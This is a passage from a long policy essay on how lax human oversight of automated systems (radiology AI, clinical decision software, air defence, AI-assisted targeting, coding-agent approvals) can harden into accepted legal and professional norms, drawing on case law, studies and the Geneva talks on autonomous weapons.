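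| Rule | If 10 of the 100 skip clear scans | If 90 skip them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence (*The T.J. Hooper*) | Depends on costs and risks, with custom as evidence for the patient | Depends on costs and risks, with custom as evidence for the radiologist |
| Older American medical rule | Patient probably wins | Radiologist probably wins |
| *Bolam* alone | Radiologist wins if the ten are a responsible body of opinion | Radiologist probably wins |
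| *Bolam* with *Bolitho* | Radiologist wins if experts can also defend the practice logically | Radiologist wins if experts can defend the practice logically |
| 2024 restatement | Patient probably wins | Custom favours the radiologist, but the jury may disagree |

Under ordinary negligence, the result depends largely on how often the AI is wrong. Say a radiologist costs $200 an hour and takes three minutes to read a scan, so B is $10. If one in 2,000 scans the AI marks as clear hides a tumour, and a radiologist would catch 60 percent of those, the probability that a reading catches a missed tumour is 0.0003. Reading every scan is then worthwhile if a missed tumour does more than about $33,000 of harm, and most juries would accept that it does. If only one in 50,000 hides a tumour, the threshold rises to about $833,000. The average harm could be below that, because some missed tumours would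 have killed the patient anyway and others grow slowly. A radiologist who didn't read every scan would then have a respectable defence, particularly if she spent the time she saved on suspicious scans.

Under the older American rule, following the AI becomes legally safe once enough colleagues do the same, even if nobody has tested it or knows its error rate. The first radiologists to stop reading scans that the AI marks as clear take a legal risk, but each one who joins them reduces the risk for the next. Under *Bolam* alone, the practice could become legally safe while most radiologists still read every scan.

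Once most radiologists have stopped reading scans that AI marks as clear, reading them could carry a legal risk. A radiologist who opens one, sees a faint shadow and orders a biopsy may injure a healthy patient. The patient's lawyer could then point out that most of her colleagues would have left the scan alone. She could defend herself by showing that the shadow justified a biopsy, but a colleague who never opened the scan would have no biopsy to justify.

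The patient still has an answer under the medical rules, because the American formula refers to "customary and proper" methods and *Bolam* requires doctors to accept the practice as proper. Ninety radiologists may skip the scans even though none would defend doing so in court, especially while their manuals forbid it. They would then share a habit but not a professional opinion that it is proper, a distinction that also matters for custom in international law. *Bolitho* lets a judge enforce this distinction. Experts have a logical basis for trusting the AI if they can cite tests of its error rate, but not if they can say only that everybody does it.

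### How mock jurors treat disagreement with an AI

A radiologist choosing whether to trust the software may care less about legal doctrine than about what a jury would do. Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have given hypothetical ones to members of the public. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. One group of 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another of 682 read about one who missed a cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI system, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentages who sided with the patient:

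| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| AI also missed it, and 1 percent of its negative results are wrong | 34.0 | 56.4 |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9 | 78.7 |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8 | 73.1 |

Disagreeing with a correct AI hurt the radiologist in both cases. Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave no statistically significant protection unless participants also knew its error rate. Jurors who think this way would pressure radiologists to follow the AI's alarms but give them little reason to stop reading scans the AI marks as clear.

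Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic", and that error rates remind them it can fail. This explains why false alarms helped the radiologist, but the 1 percent figure may have worked differently. A system with that rate is fairly reliable, so participants may have concluded that anyone could have missed a bleed it missed. The same figure would count against a radiologist who had never opened the scan, because one missed abnormality in every 100 scans marked clear is 20 times the higher rate in the example above, and would make the cost of reading those scans easy to justify.

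These participants answered alone after reading a short description, so the experiment measures a first reaction. Real jurors deliberate, and they hear experts explain what radiologists customarily do, which is the evidence that the medical rules make important. The experiment may exaggerate the effect of an AI's alarm, since a plaintiff's lawyer can make any missed lesion look obvious. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a specialist once jurors can see the abnormality. However, most malpractice cases settle, and lawyers negotiate with a jury's likely reaction in mind.

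The researchers then tested whether a change in workflow would make radiologists seem less liable. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, published in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7 percent when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9 percent when she had also read it beforehand without the AI.

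Reading the scan first lets the radiologist form an opinion before the software can influence it. But participants knew only that she had read the scan twice, so they would have given her the same credit if her first reading had been careless. Reading twice also takes time, which hospitals often buy AI to save. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality, as in the tumour example.

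Baird describes the pressure on radiologists: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who gives in to a false alarm is less likely to end up in court, but the patient has to have further tests.

Doctors may put similar pressure on other doctors whose decisions they judge. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians a case about a woman harmed by her chemotherapy dose. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

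When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave the doctor who accepted it an average rating of 5.45 and the one who rejected it 4.74. German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it similarly. Doctors therefore seem safest when they follow both the AI and professional custom. If skipping clear scans became customary, a radiologist who read one anyway would be departing from both.

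The study used one cancer case and a tool that the hospital already used routinely, so it may not apply to a missed tumour. Its finding about German physicians is also less well supported than the one about Americans. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that physicians, too, responded to the combination of AI advice and standard care, but the statistical test for that combination was not significant in this smaller group. The physicians may simply have favoured accepting the AI's advice in general. German courts rely heavily on the experts they appoint, so such a preference among physicians could matter more than one among jurors.

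### When doctors get out of practice

A radiologist can usefully disagree with an AI only if she can still read scans well without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors' performance without AI changed after they began using it regularly. A colonoscopy lets a doctor look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the data came from four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 but still performed some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers could compare unassisted procedures from before and after.

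Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of unassisted colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 percent afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*. The 95 percent confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be slight or very large. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

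The study was observational, and other things may have changed when the centres introduced AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Osmani gives the example of workload, since the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled afterwards. Tired doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

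Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have paid less attention because they had grown used to having help, rather than forgotten how to find adenomas. If so, a few weeks without AI might restore their performance. There is also contrary evidence from elsewhere. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes research by Okumura and colleagues as "a reassuring signal" about AI-assisted colonoscopy. The Polish result is a good reason to measure unassisted performance wherever doctors adopt such tools, but it is too early to assume that the same decline will happen everywhere.

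A real decline would affect the law as well as patients. If a court compares a doctor with her colleagues and all of them have become worse at finding adenomas, the court will expect less of her. A patient whose doctor missed an adenoma might then have no claim, even though the same doctor would have found it two years earlier. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the patient could argue that the whole profession had let its skills decline, using the earlier detection rates as evidence.

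### Software that doctors are able to check

American device law also relies on doctors to check software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain decision-support software is not a medical device, so its makers do not have to meet device requirements such as review before sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this exemption in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and corrected slightly on 29 January.

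To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgment. Its maker must intend to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation.

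The AI in the tumour example fails the first condition because it analyses scans, so it remains a device. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure, using a patient's records and published guidelines, can qualify. The FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language what information the software uses, how its developers built and tested it, and how the patient's details led to the recommendation. The output should also show when expected information is missing. In one of the agency's examples, software that ranks treatments for depression remains a device because the doctor cannot see the full studies behind the ranking.

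The January guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version in some respects. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji expects the changes to bring generative AI into wider use for diagnosis, but warns that they could increase automation bias and the loss of skills.

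The condition about independent review only requires that a doctor be able to review the recommendation independently. Doctors may well ignore the explanation, given how quickly the physicians in Singapore learned to dismiss a prompt about catheters. If few doctors open it, most patients receive a recommendation that neither the FDA nor their doctor has examined.

The explanation can still be useful if only a few people read it. A hospital can study it before buying the software, and a doctor can consult it in a difficult case. Occasional checks can also expose a repeated fault. Suppose the software overlooks a drug warning in 100 of 10,000 recommendations, and doctors check 2 percent of them all. They would examine about two of the faulty recommendations, and one report could lead the maker to fix the fault. But about 98 patients would already have received faulty advice that nobody checked.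 "Can review" therefore offers some protection against such faults, but very little to a patient whose doctor doesn't check.

The FDA already considers how doctors behave in one respect. It excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because a doctor "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis for the software's recommendation, and because automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. A doctor with 40 patients to see in a morning may have no more time, even if none of her decisions is urgent in the FDA's sense. If the agency can predict that doctors will not check software in an emergency, it could also consider evidence that they don't check it during routine work.

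The statute makes that harder because it refers to the maker's intent, which doctors' habits do not change. But according to the guidance, some developers may need usability testing to show that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation. Developers could include a few wrong recommendations in those tests and count how many the doctors reject under a normal workload.

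## Air defence and targeting: how military practice shapes the meaning of human control

A court can decide how much weight a custom deserves when doctors and patients disagree, but no court regularly tells armed forces how closely an operator must watch a weapon. Military habit therefore has more influence over the standard. Campaigners and many governments want the law to require *meaningful human control*. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British organisation Article 36 with making that phrase central to the debate. From 2013, Article 36 published papers arguing for a legal duty to keep such control over individual attacks.

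US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. It also does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander who decides to switch on a missile-defence battery for the night has arguably exercised judgment over everything it fires at before morning.

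Neither "appropriate" human judgment nor "meaningful human control" has an agreed definition. In 2018 the United States told other governments that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that no single level of judgment suited every weapon and situation. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* calls the campaigners' phrase "a loaded political concept". Noah Tan writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that even the term "autonomous weapons" is disputed within Pentagon policy.

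### From controlling to supervising

Air defence systems track aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 armed forces use them. People who worry about autonomous weapons have mostly paid little attention to these systems because they assume the systems work under strict limits.

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss think this assumption shows how a standard can change without anyone debating it. A *norm*, in their sense, is an understanding of appropriate conduct, which may be limited to a particular group. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) criticise other scholars for focusing on norms that arise through deliberation, as when campaigners persuade governments to adopt a rule. Norms can also arise from the way people develop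 and use weapons. Many of these are *procedural* norms, about the proper way to do a job, and they can contradict *fundamental* ones, such as the protection of civilians.

An incoming missile may leave an air defence crew less than a minute to respond, so engineers automated the tasks people did too slowly. In a simplified account, the machine first took over tracking objects on the radar, then classifying them as friendly or hostile, then ranking the threats, and finally recommending or carrying out the launch. Each change had a technical justification, and none required anyone to decide how much human control was enough. But an operator who no longer classifies objects has less basis for questioning the machine's classification. By the end, the operator supervises a process that runs faster than a person can follow, much as Bainbridge described in process plants.

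Bode and Huelss argue that this reduced role came to seem normal. Militaries trained crews for it, and manufacturers exported systems designed around it. By the time governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, many already owned such systems.

Bode and Watts studied a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and accidents involving four of them. They conclude that automation left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They argue that human control has become meaningless in two ways. Operators often can't deliberate because the system is too fast and complex, and what counts as control has shrunk with each task handed to the machine.

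Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, distinguishes norms that grow out of practice, which are a kind of de facto norm, from those that states work out in public. Bode worries that diplomats could spend years negotiating a demanding definition of human control while their own armed forces operate by a weaker one.

### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22–23 March, one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

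In the first case, the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew operating the system had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat and had given little attention to spotting false alarms.

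The crew therefore had the authority, as overseers, to disagree, but nobody had prepared them for a situation in which they needed to. A drill with planted false alarms might have revealed the problem before the war.

Human control was weaker still in the second case, because the officer in charge had not decided to attack. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the officer ordered the launchers into a ready state, and the battery fired because it was set to engage automatically.

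In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which counts against the idea that everybody had accepted their reduced role. Bode and Watts acknowledge that accidents have led to some tactical changes, but say that militaries never asked whether they should keep automating these systems. Both points can be true, because a military can correct one battery's procedures and still treat supervision by a hurried operator as normal.

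### Objections to the argument

Accidents are a poor sample for judging a whole class of weapons. The Defense Science Board found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, at least eight of them successfully. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties within reach of about 60 Patriot units, so there were millions of occasions when a unit could have made a mistake. Even a very low error rate would cause some deaths. A slower system with more human control might have saved three airmen but let a missile reach a crowded base.

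Bode and Watts could fairly reply that they studied what operators can do, which the overall success rate doesn't measure. But that leaves open whether more control would have saved lives. Crews might also have accepted the reduced role because they had good reason to think it worked, and the catalogue can't show whether they had such reason.

Other critics think the argument should look for control in the decisions made before the operator's task begins. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, argues that the debate no longer reflects how armed forces plan and make decisions. Planners choose an area, set rules on when to fire and decide which weapons to send. The Modern War Institute article likewise counts a weapon's designers, and the planner who authorises its use in a region, among the people who can exercise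 meaningful control. On this view, an operator's small role may follow a long series of careful human decisions.

These critics are right that much control is exercised early. Bode partly agrees, saying in ERC's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* that many of the choices that determine human control are made during design and that users can change little afterwards. But planning can't replace oversight when the facts change. No one planning the defence of Kuwait could have known that a particular Tornado would fail to identify itself. Either someone had to notice the failure at the time, or the planners had to decide beforehand that the system should not fire in doubtful cases.

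Bode and Watts therefore treat the operator's role at the moment of use as decisive. They list three conditions: the operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's decisions without over-trusting it. The operator must also be able to call off the attack. The list resembles Article 14(4) of the AI Act, and in both, the power to stop the system is the easiest part to test.

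Air defence is also a limited guide to other targeting, because most of it is aimed at attacking machines in airspace with few civilians. Someone can accept a hurried supervisor for that purpose and still reject one for an attack on a person in a city. Bode and Huelss describe the danger that people will apply the same standard to both without noticing the difference.

### Why silent habit is not yet law

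Two doctrines can give state practice legal force. The first is *customary international law*, which binds states without a treaty. The Statute of the International Court of Justice describes it as "evidence of a general practice accepted as law". A customary rule requires both general and consistent conduct by states and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or permits the conduct.

The court applied the second requirement strictly in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), holding that the "frequency, or even habitual character of the acts is not in itself enough". States follow many routines out of courtesy, convenience or tradition. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, also distinguished a practice accepted as law from mere usage or habit in its 2018 conclusions on identifying custom. Radiologists who skip scans but would not defend doing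 so in court have a habit, not a practice they accept as law.

Air defence practice does not clearly meet either requirement. Eighty-nine armed forces may own such systems, but they don't necessarily run them in the same way, and they keep many of their procedures secret. According to the commission's commentary, other states must at least know of a practice before it can help form custom. On legal belief, governments have usually presented these systems as technical solutions to fast attacks, and have seldom argued that a supervisor with a minute to decide is sufficient control under international law.

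The second doctrine concerns treaties. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". This rule could apply to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. If the parties all applied this duty in the same way, and understood each other to be agreeing on its meaning, their practice would help to define it. Similar conduct by governments that have never discussed the matter does not establish an agreement. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, so their practice cannot establish an agreement among its parties.

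The commission says that a state's failure to react may still show that it accepts a practice as law, if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. A similar rule applies to agreement on a treaty's meaning. Bode and Watts want militaries to make their operating practices public so that others can scrutinise them. Other states could then object, but if they learned of a practice and said nothing, their silence would be stronger evidence of acceptance than it is now.

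Habit can also influence the law before the habit itself becomes law. It is natural to judge what is "feasible" by what armed forces ordinarily manage to do. If every army reviews targets in a minute, a commander can argue that ten minutes was not feasible, even though the armies chose their own staffing. Governments also draft new rules around equipment they already own. Directive 3000.09 exempts certain operator-supervised systems from its senior review if they defend occupied bases and ships against sudden or massed attack. The exemption applies only to targeting objects, not people. Here one government deliberately wrote a long-standing practice into policy and limited its scope.

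### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024 the news outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published allegations about how the Israeli military had chosen people to attack in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers said a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, the army began relying on Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system about 90 percent accurate. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval".

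The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently to check that an attack would comply with international law.

The allegations come from anonymous sources, and outsiders have no logs to check them against. Six accounts cannot show how common the 20-second review was. But the denial addresses only part of the report, because it concerns the procedure analysts were required to follow, and the officers were describing what they did.

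If the officers' account is accurate, the review could hardly have corrected the system. Of 1,000 names, about 100 would be wrong. Suppose that 90 of those 100 were men. Confirming the target's sex would then remove ten mistakes and leave 90. Even an attentive reviewer who followed the procedure perfectly would do no better, because the check didn't address the main way the list could be wrong. The army tested the software on a sample of several hundred names, but that test didn't measure whether its officers could catch the remaining errors.

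Israel's denial also matters legally, because Israel insisted on independent examination of targets rather than arguing that 20 seconds is enough. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it departs from it but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it. Israel's response is similar. Even if many armies secretly reviewed targets in 20 seconds, their public statements would count against a customary rule permitting it.

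### Negotiating human control in Geneva

States have had a chance to settle the standard openly in Geneva, where a group of governmental experts has been drafting rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group works by consensus, so any participating state can block an outcome. The agreed wording in the December 2025 draft was provisional until states had agreed on everything (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). ThePrint reported that in March 2026 the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control".

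A proposal by Pakistan defines *judgment* as deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. It defines *control* as being able to act on those decisions by starting, changing or stopping the attack. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has control in this sense but may have exercised very little judgment. The Patriot crew whose battery fired automatically had neither at the moment of launch.

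The August draft had the support of the International Committee of the Red Cross. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) said it captured much of the substance of the talks and areas on which states had converged. Then, at the last session, which ended on 4 September, much of the detail disappeared. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in a Korean news magazine, compared the final version with the June draft and found that states had dropped:

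- a requirement that users be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the system's operation well enough;
- a ban on use where they could not foresee and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires;
- a rule that only a person could make or approve substantial changes to the targets or mission while the weapon was operating;
- a limit on how many attacks the weapon could carry out by itself.

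The third item would have mattered most for the operator's role, because it reserved a specific decision for a person during the operation. According to Hankyoreh 21, the United States and others also had the phrase "human control" removed, after a dispute over whether "human" should qualify both judgment and control or only judgment.

The cuts included a provision for people to review targets identified by AI before a strike. The *Washington Post* attributed the cuts mainly to American and Russian diplomats. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan Jingjing, 2026), a summary by China's state news agency, says the newspaper relied on three people familiar with the matter and documents it had seen. The United States and Russia each reportedly brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review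 Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) adds that the revisions came in the last 15 hours of the talks.

Hankyoreh 21's account of the public sessions describes objections from other countries too. Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "traceability" were unclear, and Turkey called absolute predictability unrealistic for systems that learn. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, and does not require foreseeing everything a weapon will do. The United States considered the ban on unforeseeable effects redundant. Austria protested that the provision had long been in the draft without any delegation objecting, but the protest failed because the group's rules did not treat years of silence as agreement.

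If Bode and Huelss are right, this resistance is to be expected, because states that have grown used to a reduced human role will see little need for strict rules. But the outcome fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that powerful states wanted freedom to build new weapons, said so in a negotiation and used the consensus rule to get their way. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would need evidence of where the negotiators got their idea of adequate control, such as instructions that cite existing air defence systems.

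The final report contains an agreed description of the weapons. The legal scholar Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it covers a combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari points out that the word "capable" could extend the description to loosely connected sensors and software that merely might contribute to such an attack.

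The word "intervention" raises a problem familiar from data-protection law. If a 20-second approval counts as an intervention, a network that cannot fire without one falls outside the description, however little thought the officer gives it. A network that could attack without approval may fall within the description even when a careful officer checks every target. The description therefore depends on what the technology can do. It leaves the quality of the human's work to other rules, and the states had just deleted several of them.

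Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In November the convention's 128 parties failed to agree to negotiate one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules to preserve meaningful human control. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument.

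That number helps explain why existing practice has not become a customary rule. A large share of the world's governments openly dispute that current law is enough. Meanwhile, armed forces will have two more years to buy, use and grow accustomed to these weapons.

### Washington and its suppliers

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum requiring an update of US Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to Tan Jingjing, but the government had not published the new version by late September. The existing directive contains provisions similar to some of those deleted in Geneva. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes it as a response to a procurement system that couldn't keep up with technology. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines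 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 2 December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it. A command created to field autonomous weapons quickly will also develop habits in operating them, possibly before any dispute has tested the revised directive.

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military under contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that the best current models were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, and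 objected to a company dictating how it could operate.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

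Anthropic and the Pentagon said similar things about weapons with no human involved, so much of their disagreement was over who should have the power to rule them out. Tests could support or refute Anthropic's claim about reliability, but a private company has no public mandate to set military policy. A weakness of the Pentagon's appeal to lawful use is that international law contains no agreed measure of human control, and the department can rewrite the directive that calls for "appropriate" judgment.

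OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. Its published terms bar the military from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction offers little protection if none of those rules requires human control for a particular weapon. OpenAI said the agreement referred to the rules as they stood at the time, so a later, less strict directive would not change what the contract permits.

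## What the cases share and where they differ

Armed forces largely decide for themselves how closely an operator must watch a weapon. In credit, hiring, insurance and driving, a court or regulator has looked at what people were doing, usually after a complaint or a crash. The table compares all seven cases. Its last column lists who gained from the way people worked. Those who gained did not always win the dispute that followed.

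| Case | Written rule | Observed practice | Reading the authority used | Who gained from the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People can effectively oversee high-risk systems | No record yet, as the duty starts in December 2027 | None yet; the wording suggests capability, but the first proof is paperwork | Nobody yet, though the delay suits firms with fast approval screens |
| Coding agents | The user approves each command (a product default, not a law) | Users approve 97 percent of prompts | Anthropic tested capability, with the average user as the pass mark | Anthropic, and users spared the prompts |
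| Credit and hiring | Extra duties if no person takes a real part in the decision | Lenders refuse nearly all low scores; managers barely look at low-rated candidates | Observed practice | Lenders and employers |
| Insurance denials | A doctor decides whether care is necessary | An average of 1.2 seconds per denial | Observed practice, as alleged | Insurers |
| Driver assistance | The driver watches the road | Drivers use phones and learn to satisfy the warnings | Observed practice, as misuse the maker should foresee | Carmakers, and drivers who want to do something else |
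| Medicine | Doctors give the care that competent colleagues give | In the invented example, most radiologists skip scans marked clear | Custom once set the standard and is now more often evidence | Doctors and hospitals |
| Military targeting | "Appropriate" human judgment, in US policy | About a minute to decide; an alleged 20 seconds per target | Each state mostly judges its own procedures | Armed forces |

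In credit, hiring, insurance and driving, the authorities treated behaviour as evidence against an organisation, but in medical law, common behaviour has sometimes determined what the duty was. No legal authority decided any of these cases by testing overseers on known errors. The US road-safety regulator came closest by analysing crashes. Anthropic ran such a test on coding agents, but it was also deciding whether to change its own product.

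### How a habit becomes a norm

A habit can turn into an accepted standard in five steps, although some cases skip a step or take them in a different order.

1. People stop looking closely. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".
2. Someone adds the habits up. One unread approval looks like a lapse, but a 97 percent approval rate looks like a fact about how people use the product.
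3. An organisation changes a default or a workload to fit the figures.
4. The new pattern becomes the benchmark for normal care, and anyone who checks more seems slow.
5. A company, lawyer or official cites the benchmark in guidance, lobbying or litigation.

The third step is probably the hardest to reverse, because once her employer expects 400 files a day, a caseworker who has grown careless can no longer simply decide to read the files again. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, had this problem. According to the EDPS, many employees processed notices without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume.

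Coding agents are furthest along in this process. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 the share of Claude Code's active command-line users who had a rule pre-approving some commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The company had already cited its usage data to a US standards agency, and it changed the default in August. But no regulator has adopted the argument, so the practice is still only a de facto norm.

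The insurance case skipped the first step, because Cigna's doctors had not been reviewing claims carefully to begin with. Executives described similar systems across the industry, which is the start of a benchmark, but a federal judge refused at an early stage to accept pushing a button as a doctor's decision. Hiring stopped at the third step. Employers had organised their work around quick rejections, and the British regulator's draft guidance then classed such rejections as automated. In credit, lenders' habit of relying on the score brought the score itself under stricter rules.

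Tesla's chief executive tried to move the benchmark for driver assistance by approving of texting while driving, but traffic law did not change. A jury and a regulator had already held the company partly responsible for inattention it could predict. Air defence reached the fourth step long ago, through equipment and training. The United States wrote part of the practice into policy, but the practice has not become international law.

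The example of radiologists who skip clear scans is hypothetical, so it doesn't show that anyone has completed the path. But the older American medical rule would have let radiologists complete it without anyone approving the practice. Offices could reach the third step before the AI Act's duty starts.

### When courts defer to what organisations build

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of *legal endogeneity* helps explain the last two steps. According to the theory, the law takes part of its meaning from the organisations it is supposed to control. When a legislature passes a vague rule, organisations respond with visible structures, such as policies and complaint procedures, which their lawyers and managers present as compliance. These structures spread until judges treat them as signs that an organisation obeys the law, even if the structures have little effect.

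Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested this on a random sample of 1,024 US federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges deferred more to structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, and eventually inferred from their mere presence that an employer had not discriminated. Judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little power, or when the legal theory required judges to rule on something about the organisation that they could not observe.

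Human oversight may well be treated the same way, because the rules are vague, few of them define a measurable result, and a reviewer's attention is very hard to observe. A judge who can't tell whether a reviewer was paying attention may accept a training certificate instead.

The theory does not fit user habits exactly, however, because Edelman and colleagues studied formal structures. An employer is unlikely to defend itself by saying that its staff don't read the files, so the habit first has to become a procedure. If the benefits office rewrote its manual so that caseworkers merely "confirm" recommendations on claims under a certain sum, the manual would match the log, and an inspector comparing the two would find no gap. Changing a default has a similar effect, since people who follow it are using the product as its maker intends.

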